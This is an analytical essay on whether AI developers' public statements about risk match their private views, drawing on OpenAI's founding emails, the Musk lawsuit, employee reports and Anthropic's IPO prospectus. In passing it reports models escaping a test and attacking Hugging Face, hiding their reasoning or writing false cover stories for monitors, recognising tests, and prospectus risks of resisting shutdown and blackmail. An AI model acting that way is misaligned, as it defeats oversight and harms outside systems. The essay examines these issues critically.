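The Charter brought the public account into line with Sutskever's expectation, but safety, its stated reason, may not have been the whole reason. According to KTVU's summary of the 2026 closing arguments, OpenAI said it dropped open source from its formal mission in 2022 to avoid speeding up its competitors. If that was already the main reason in 2018, the Charter cited safety in place of competition. An email Andrej Karpathy wrote that winter seems to support this, because he warned that open research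 might help Google "for free". But Karpathy had left OpenAI for Tesla, and although Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever, that doesn't establish that they agreed with it.

### The reported claim about China

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, rests partly on unnamed sources. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises one of its claims. In 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he reportedly said, "I've heard things." He promised proof but never supplied it. The officials investigated and found no sign of such a project, and one later called the claim a "sales pitch". Kanchwala gives no response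 from OpenAI to this allegation.

The officials' findings suggest that the claim was unsupported, but it was threat inflation only if Altman also claimed more than he or OpenAI believed. His reported answer is the best evidence on this. If the quotation is accurate, he presented rumours as established fact, much as Tony Blair claimed that the intelligence on Iraq had put the matter "beyond doubt". Like Blair, Altman may still have believed what he said.

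The emails contain one exchange about China as a threat. On 21 July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about China's published plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. Musk feared that China would steal OpenAI's work. A Chinese Manhattan Project, in which China made its own breakthroughs, would be a different threat. Altman was not among the recipients, so the exchange doesn't show what he thought.

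Brockman answered that OpenAI would have to become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at an unspecified later date, a "government project". OpenAI (2024) reproduced this email but mentioned only the for-profit stage in its own summary of the exchange. Brockman's mention of a government project makes it more plausible that OpenAI was seeking government money in 2017, but it doesn't confirm what Altman said about China.

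OpenAI's plans that month were mainly about competing with Google rather than China. On 12 July, Sutskever set out how many computer chips OpenAI needed and compared its position with that of Google, Facebook and DeepMind. He hoped that new hardware could put OpenAI on an "almost equal footing with Google". If officials heard that OpenAI needed billions to keep up with China while its founders were working out how to keep up with Google, OpenAI was substituting a foreign threat for a commercial one. The founders' concern with Google is well documented, but the account of what officials heard depends on the New Yorker's sources. Developers still invoke Chinese competition, so it remains useful to distinguish the competitor they name in public from the one they plan around in private.

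### The "countries plan"

The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI's leaders had considered making governments compete to fund the company. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Brockman reportedly suggested that OpenAI could instead enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war.

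Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at its competitor Anthropic, called the plan "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would need to give OpenAI money. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is safest for itself and all end up worse off. Clark said the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Executives reportedly liked it and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting.

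OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. Former employees and the New Yorker, which said it had reviewed documents from the time, said the plan was real. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), the legal scholar Kate Klonick and the two reporters discussed the plan as a national security concern.

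The two sides agree that people at OpenAI discussed how the company might deal with several governments at once. They disagree about whether the aim was cooperation or competition, and about how serious the discussion was. A budget for the plan or a letter to a foreign ministry would help show how serious it was.

The plan to make governments bid against each other would have contradicted what OpenAI was telling the public. In the draft Charter, the founders worried that AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and the bidding would probably encourage such a race. But Brockman had expressed the same worry privately in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

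The plan is weak evidence of a gap between OpenAI's public account and its internal assessment, because OpenAI dropped it. A company that considers a reckless idea and rejects it is not planning around it. The reported reason for the rejection is more revealing. If executives gave up the plan only because staff might leave, the staff took the danger of a race more seriously than their leaders did.

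### Musk v. OpenAI

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Thousands of pages of evidence were public by then, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves.

In a December 2018 email, Musk lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out when it released the email in 2024. Trial exhibits later showed that the name was "Demis", PC Gamer reported. OpenAI may have removed the name out of courtesy, but its launch announcement had also omitted it.

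Witnesses also described earlier fears from memory. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's claim that Larry Page had called him a "specieist". Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified that when Musk left in 2018, he seemed to want to race towards AGI in case someone else misused it. Achiam said that he told Musk this was unsafe and that Musk called him a "jackass". Both accounts fit the emails, but Musk was a party to the case and Achiam held a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million.

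Brockman's journal got far more attention, although its published passages are mostly about company structure, control and money. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that if OpenAI said it was committed to the non-profit and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". Roytburg (2026) reported in *Musk vs. Altman* that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from the journal when she sent the case to trial. According to The Next Web, she wrote that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive".

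OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer passages in reply. In context, it is at least as natural to read the November sentence as a decision not to make a promise that might prove false. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit. Context helps Brockman less with another line, in which he admitted that Musk could "correctly" complain that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit.

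Even if Brockman misled Musk about the company's structure, that doesn't show that OpenAI misled the public about AI. The closest these passages come to describing a threat is Brockman's worry about what would happen if Musk started a competitor.

On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so OpenAI won without any finding about what the journal meant or whether anyone had lied. In the tobacco case, by contrast, Judge Kessler decided what the companies had known and intended.

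### How to read private correspondence

Litigants choose excerpts that help them. In one filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. The notes of the September 2017 call, as OpenAI printed them, show him asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also some kind of corporation. The lawyers left out the transition, which reversed the emphasis.

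OpenAI's selection, released in 2024, also has problems. It gives the same time, 2:17 p.m. on 20 September 2017, for three replies to Brockman and Sutskever's letter about Musk's control. *OpenAI Email Archives* dates the last of them, in which Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit, to the following morning. The later date would mean that Altman had a night to think before taking that position, rather than taking it at once. Critics should therefore compare copies when trying to establish what someone believed on a particular day.

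Private messages can also be attempts to persuade. When Altman wrote that someone other than Google should build AI first, he was asking for support from Musk, who was "obsessed" with Hassabis and Google dominating the technology, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). Suppose there was a 90% chance that Altman would write that sentence if he feared Google, and a 60% chance if he merely wanted Musk's help. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, meaning the sentence is 1.5 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance that Altman feared Google at 60%.

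The letter about Musk's control is stronger evidence because it was risky to send. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the letter's writers committed to stay. If they had a 50% chance of sending it when they feared a dictatorship and a 5% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the letter raises the probability that they feared one from 50% to 91%.

But the journal suggests another motive, a desire for money and independence. That same month, Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". If this motive raises the 5% to 25%, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 67%. The journal contains little about threats, but it affects how much weight to give a letter about one.

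Another difficulty is that some of the ideas in the emails were only brainstorming. Within about a year, OpenAI's founders discussed merging with a chip company, selling a digital currency to the public, and joining Tesla, and none of these happened. An idea deserves more weight if several people repeat it over time and then spend money on it. The fear of Google meets these criteria better than anything else in the emails. All four founders expressed it, over nearly three years, and the day after the launch they gave each member of the founding team a $100,000 raise because they expected DeepMind to try to hire people away. The raises show a fear of losing staff to DeepMind, which is a lesser fear than dictatorship, but also that the rivalry affected OpenAI's budget.

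The founders may never have put their most sensitive discussions in writing. In December 2018, Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". A search for messages about those subjects would find less than the founders said, and might find only what they were comfortable recording.

One company's early years also cannot represent the whole industry. In July 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit with 55 employees, and its founders could settle strategy among themselves by email. Today's developers have thousands of staff, lawyers who warn them about lawsuits, and formal risk reports that several departments review. No similar collection of correspondence exists for Google DeepMind, so outsiders cannot compare what OpenAI's founders feared about Hassabis with what he was writing about them.

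## What employees say, and whose view counts as the internal one

Outsiders seldom see what executives at today's AI companies write to each other, so much of the recent evidence comes from employees who talk to reporters, sign letters or resign. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 16,000 employees, judging by LinkedIn profiles.

An employee can be a good witness to events, such as a test result, her warning to an executive about it, and his reply. Documents may confirm or contradict her account. She is a much weaker witness to what the company believes, because she knows only some of her colleagues. Her own fears are evidence of the staff's views, which may differ from the official assessment, the leaders' views, and the assumptions behind the budget.

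### The emails at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the New York Times published *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). It reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article, executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI then added no security measures.

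The reporters had seen messages in which the employees raised the problem, so the evidence for that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. They relied on the employees, who were not authorised to speak, for the claim that nothing changed afterwards. Executives did answer the warning, although the headline was that OpenAI ignored it. Their answer reveals more than silence would have, because it suggests that someone senior had heard the concern and put the schedule first.

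Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, according to the article in DT Next. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development.

The emails alone do not establish a gap between OpenAI's public account and its internal assessment, because the reporters quote no public statements by OpenAI about test monitoring from that time. If OpenAI was assuring people that it monitored its tests closely, the executives who read the emails had reason to doubt that assurance. If it was saying nothing publicly, the emails show only a planning assumption that the existing monitoring was good enough to keep to the release date.

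It also matters which executives knew. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Altman could therefore have made a reassuring statement in good faith even if Brockman or Stuckey would have known it was doubtful.

### Two dozen sources

A broader Axios report on 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. In tests, these models had become difficult or impossible to control. The most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders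 thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that stricter safety rules might now slow its model releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The company cited a recent model whose pretraining, the first main stage of training, it had delayed to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson disputed that many employees are worried.

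"Many" is the hardest word in the report to check. If only 1% of the two companies' staff held this view, that would be about 160 people, and a reporter could find two dozen sources as easily as if 80% held it. Some of the sources worked outside the companies, and those inside were partly describing what their colleagues thought.

The sources' accounts of the tests are more useful because they can be checked. If a model wrote a misleading explanation, the company should have a record of it. An outside reviewer with access could ask for that record without settling how many people found the explanation alarming.

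### What leaders were saying at the time

Executives voiced concern in public. In July, Altman told reporters in Washington that he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes that essay and one by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published two days before the Axios report. Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits, with progress beyond them depending on how well developers understood their models' behaviour. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

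The leaders and the Axios sources therefore described much the same threat, that models would become too capable for people to control, but they differed on timing and remedy. Altman spoke of a need that would grow as models improved, while the sources were describing models that already existed. Some of the sources wanted to halt model training, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

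This disagreement would mean that leaders are understating the threat only if they privately shared the more urgent view. Several employees said that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. If so, the executives sincerely believe the risks are milder, and their public statements may match their private views. Other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which suggests that the executives understand the danger and carry on anyway. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the Axios report included no response from executives to the accusation about profits.

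People can also disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the risk. An executive might agree with the company's most frightened researcher about the risk and still keep training models because he thinks a less careful competitor would take the lead if he stopped. To find out whether he shares the researcher's fear, someone would have to ask him how likely he thinks a disaster is and when it might happen, separately from what the company should do.

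### A letter with names on it

In addition to anonymous sources, the evidence includes a public statement by employees of several AI companies. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, warns that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

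In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI employees, 191 from Google employees and 62 from Meta employees. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared a slightly later count with the number of employees on LinkedIn. His figures appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

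| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are minimums. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, or may have been away. The differences between the companies are hard to interpret because they could reflect how worried employees are, how hard the organisers worked in each office, or how safe it felt to sign.

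The letter is also less independent of the employers than it looks. Altman said OpenAI helped shape its wording, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within about a day. Many employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names, although some may have signed before they knew their employer approved.

The signatories agreed on a request, but the comments that 70 of them left show that they disagreed about the threat. One OpenAI researcher thought an arms race with China was the much larger danger. An Anthropic engineer wrote that the pace of development was not yet dangerous. A Meta data scientist expected good outcomes but took the chance of a catastrophe seriously, while another OpenAI employee was "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy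 at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Careful wording made this breadth possible. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, praised the drafters for not spelling out the full threat, because more people could then sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objected to the vagueness. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape from tests and hack other companies, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. If he is right, a letter from employees can understate what they believe.

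### Private fear and public phrasing

Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of that kind of understatement when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed "Pacing the Frontier". IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

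This is a direct allegation of a gap, but Coxon named no one. Testing it would require comparing a particular executive's interview with something the same person said privately at about the same time.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what developers believe. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that current models were not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* reports that his colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, also said AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction.

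Hubinger's reply supports Coxon on what some senior staff believe. It is weaker support for the claim that they hide it, since Hubinger gave his own estimate publicly. They also use different timeframes, since Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away and Hubinger's estimate covers ten years.

Researchers had been publishing such numbers for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic that week as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A view can be published and still be unknown to most people, as the findings in Exxon's peer-reviewed climate papers were. A claim that a company hid its staff's fears therefore depends on what the company told the audience in question, and not only on whether the information was available somewhere.

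Coxon's strongest evidence goes against his own argument. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that it would as the pressure increased. He had worked there for only four months, so he may have missed a good deal, but he was reporting what he had seen first-hand rather than forecasting.

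He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving them up is hard to explain if he didn't mean what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger or about what his colleagues believed. Coxon's comparison of the two companies complicates the Axios report. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to win the race.

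### Who talks and who gets quoted

People who are frightened or angry have more reason to contact a reporter than people who think things are going well. Early in 2026, Axios reported that most people at AI companies "remain bullish" about steering the technology without serious harm to society. Opinion may have changed by November, especially after the summer's security incidents. But both reports could also have been accurate throughout that period, because a company can have a contented majority and a worried minority at the same time.

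Most employees also see only a small part of the company. Someone who spends every day trying to make a model misbehave will see its worst behavior, and may not know about the safeguards another team has built around it. An engineer who works on billing may see nothing alarming. Their opinions are equally sincere, but only the tester can report what the model did.

Owning shares usually discourages employees from criticising their company, since they lose money if its value falls. Some sceptics suspect instead that stories about terrifyingly powerful models are advertising. Coxon said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he no longer had shares to promote. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price on the morning the November report appeared. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not obviously welcome the news.

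Legal agreements have kept people quiet too. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would drop them and released most former employees from the promise. So the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they had no complaints.

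Confidentiality agreements also limit what employees can say. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote an open letter saying that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported. Six of them did not give their names. An employee may be free to say that she is frightened but not which test result frightened her, so outsiders are likely to hear plenty of general alarm and few details they can check.

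OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said that they had policies too, but had not made them public. An unpublished policy may still protect employees, but without seeing it, outsiders cannot judge how much an employee's silence means.

Reporters also select which accounts to publish. The Times explains beside its OpenAI story that information from an anonymous source must be "newsworthy, credible and give readers genuine insight". The rule is sensible, but an employee's account of her team's tests going smoothly will rarely meet it. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

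Details change as other outlets repeat a story. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reported that Hubinger saw a "nonzero" chance of AI destroying humanity, when he had put it above 10%. It also described a split between executives and rank-and-file researchers, although the Axios sources had described disagreement among the researchers themselves. A critic comparing an employee's words with a company's should therefore check the original post or document.

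### What a staff survey would need to ask

An anonymous survey of a random sample of employees would avoid many of these biases. To be comparable with a company's public account, it would have to break the threat down in the same way, with questions such as these:

- How likely is it that your company's models will contribute to a catastrophe, by what route, and by what year?
- Have you worked with unreleased models, or read the results of tests on them?
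- Here is a recent public statement by your chief executive. Does it overstate the danger, understate it or match what you know of the company's own assessment?
- Have you raised a safety concern? Whom did you tell, and what happened?
- Have you kept a concern to yourself, and if so, why?

The second question matters because a recruiter's fear and a model tester's fear are evidence of different things. The third is about the company's assessment rather than the employee's opinion, since an employee may disagree with a statement that accurately represents the official view.

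Response rates would matter more than sample size. If 400 randomly chosen Anthropic employees all answered, the result for a yes-or-no question would normally be within five percentage points of the figure for the whole company. But suppose only 160 answered, and 60% of them, or 96 people, said the chief executive understated the danger. The share of the sample holding that view could be anywhere from 24%, if none of those who didn't reply agreed, to 84%, if all of them did.

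Existing surveys serve other purposes. xAI's safety framework mentions asking employees for their "views and projections" about future AI developments, according to Stelling and colleagues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including people in industry, about which safety arguments they accepted, but they were not a sample of any company's staff.

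In February 2026, Anthropic officially concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The official view therefore largely reflected the views of only those 16, and a colleague who disagreed would have been contradicting them as much as the leadership.

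The closest thing to an independent survey comes from AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. It has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to describe anonymously how their companies manage risk, and it plans to publish a report. AIWI relies partly on its recruitment method to confirm where respondents work, so they are unlikely to be a random sample. It also promises not to compare or rank employers. That may encourage honest answers, but comparing OpenAI's public account with its staff's views would require separate figures for OpenAI.

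## What developers tell investors, governments and the public

Anyone can compare what a developer tells different audiences without leaked documents or information from an employee. They can choose one threat, collect what the developer says about it to investors, officials and the public within a few months, and record the same details for each audience, such as the threat's cause and the proposed remedy.

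A developer's statements to different audiences sometimes differ only in emphasis. A shareholder wants to know how an accident would affect revenue, and a senator wants to know which law would prevent it. Contradictions about likelihood, timing or remedy are better evidence that a public account doesn't match the internal assessment. If a chief executive tells the public that a danger is one year away and tells shareholders that it is ten years away, then unless he changed his mind in between, at least one statement doesn't match what he believes. A change of mind is less likely if he made the statements close together. Outsiders can make this comparison without the company's internal documents.

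The method has an obvious blind spot. A company that tells everyone the same falsehood will look perfectly consistent.

### Anthropic in autumn 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay for the public. On 26 October, the company released a prospectus for investors in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed the risks of AI as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments had hardened his position: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he feared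 a more powerful swarm of agents could, within six to twelve months, be "capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to "risk factors", the things that could hurt shareholders, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. The table compares the essay with the passages on loss of control quoted in that story and in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

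| Field | Essay, September | Prospectus, October |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Agents as misaligned as those in July's attack, but more capable | Models that act with more autonomy and less oversight |
| Route | A lasting botnet across the internet | Resisting shutdown, blackmail, entering outsiders' systems, passing flaws to later models |
| Likelihood | "Could" | "Could" |
| Severity | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
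| Timing | Six to twelve months | No date in the quoted passages |
| Remedy | Slow the whole industry; put outside evaluators inside each company | Invest in safety and alignment |

The likelihood row is too vague to compare. Amodei gave a more precise estimate in September 2025, when he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But that figure was a year old when the prospectus came out, and it covered severe misuse and social breakdown as well as loss of control.

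The difference in severity is also less of a contradiction than it seems, because someone can expect a botnet next year and fear the end of humanity later.

The missing date matters more, because anyone who bought shares in November and kept them for a year would own them throughout the period Amodei had warned about. Nobody hid the date from investors, who could read his essay, but a careful buyer would want it listed with the other risks.

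Anthropic's public and investor accounts come closest to contradicting each other on remedies. In a review of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also read its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and wrote that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, the plan Anthropic offered investors was the same process that Amodei had given the public as his first reason to slow down.

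The two positions are compatible. Amodei had committed Anthropic to only one of his three steps, the evaluators, and had made the other two depend on other companies and governments. A company can want an industry-wide limit on the pace of development and still develop quickly until there is one. But a legislator who had read only that "we must slow the pace" would be surprised by the business plan, so the difference in emphasis is large enough to mislead. It would become a gap between the public account and the internal assessment if Anthropic's leaders privately assumed that no industry-wide limit would ever be set.

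In the essay, Amodei wanted democracies to slow down, but he also wanted to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, counted three paragraphs on computer chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. A critic might suspect substitution, thinking that Amodei mainly plans around China. But he states his fear of China openly, so readers can judge it for themselves.

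Anthropic's founders told investors about a fourth risk, "authoritarian abuse". In a letter at the front of the prospectus they promised to work with "free societies" against it, and a page earlier they described selling AI to the US government and its allies for uses that include intelligence collection, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). They have a reason to stress this threat because their remedy for it is also a line of business, though they also reported losing revenue by refusing to let customers use their models for mass surveillance.

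### An unprecedented warning, or a muted one

Most reporters found Anthropic's prospectus startling. Reuters, which saw a draft in September, observed that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Risk factors take up 28% of the final version. They take up about 14% of the prospectus from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, but that document also has to describe a rocket business.

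Mowshowitz had the opposite impression, that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his view, it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as mundane, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Both readings can be right, because reporters compared Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with his own view of the danger. Neither comparison shows whether the prospectus matches what Anthropic itself believes. The closest public evidence of that comes from its staff, especially Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

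The wording of the prospectus looks mild by comparison. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". Hubinger thought that even a responsible developer doesn't yet know how to make a superintelligence safe, but a reader of that warning may conclude that a responsible developer's models are safe. Anthropic also said there was "no assurance" its precautions would succeed, which partly counters that impression.

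In another passage, Anthropic tied the danger to systems "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". But the draft also told investors to expect AI that runs for weeks with little or no human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. The condition Anthropic attached to the danger therefore closely matches the product it described to investors. The British dossier on Iraq had a similar fault, since it gave a conditional estimate without saying how likely the condition was.

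Mowshowitz's complaint about grammar is only partly fair. Anthropic wrote about "AI systems" in general when discussing extinction, but it used the first person for lesser harms, warning that its own development work could "increase the risk that our models cause harm".

### Why risk factors say little about belief

American securities law encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact that readers needed. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. In 1995, Congress protected many corporate forecasts that carry meaningful warnings from lawsuits, but it excluded forecasts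 made in IPOs.

A company can therefore lose a great deal by omitting a risk and almost nothing by including one. Suppose lawyers would list human extinction as a risk 95% of the time if the executives feared it, and 80% of the time if they thought it far-fetched. Seeing it in the prospectus should then raise an undecided reader's confidence that the executives fear it only from 50% to 54%. Its absence would be stronger evidence, lowering that confidence from 50% to 20%.

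Anthropic's lawyers had little choice but to mention extinction in the prospectus. On 10 September, the day after Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) already discussed how they might phrase the risk. Once employees had spoken about it in public, leaving it out would have risked a lawsuit. The prospectus warning mostly repeats earlier statements, so a critic shouldn't count it as independent confirmation of them.

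Mowshowitz pointed out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Investors can't protect themselves from extinction by buying something else, so the warning is of little use for setting a price.

A long list of risks can also leave readers unable to tell which ones most worry the company's board. Anthropic's runs to 93 pages and includes extinction alongside difficulty in keeping staff, local opposition to data centres, and dependence on a few large customers. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The rules require headings and a sensible order, but they don't require a company to state how likely any risk is.

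A company can face legal liability for describing a known problem as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that described security failures as a future risk when, the shareholders alleged, executives already knew of one. A critic should therefore check whether something a company says "could" happen has already happened. Anthropic cited the summer's security incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

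The most revealing risk factors are those that another company could not have copied. Anthropic conceded that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also doubted that the insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI accident. Both admissions are specific, though neither includes a probability. If an Anthropic executive later assured a legislator that testing had shown a model to be safe, the legislator could cite the admission about testing.

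### What lawmakers hear

Some critics claim that Anthropic gives officials a calmer account of the threat than it gives the public. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin wrote that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, talks about alignment publicly but sounds little different from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when he meets officials. If he is right, Anthropic understates the threat when it talks to the people best able to act on it. Samin told readers to ask the officials, whose notes from the meetings would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

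Samin also complained that Anthropic had lobbied against mandatory safety policies and had mostly failed to support SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic did ask for changes to the bill, but after legislators made many of them, it wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* reports similar charges, including that Anthropic opposed independent agencies and whistleblower protections while appearing to favour strong oversight.

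A company can believe a threat is real and still oppose a bill meant to address it, because the bill may be badly written. It would be more telling if the company consistently objected to clauses that restricted it but never to those that restricted its rivals. Its stated fear would then seem to explain little about which rules it wanted.

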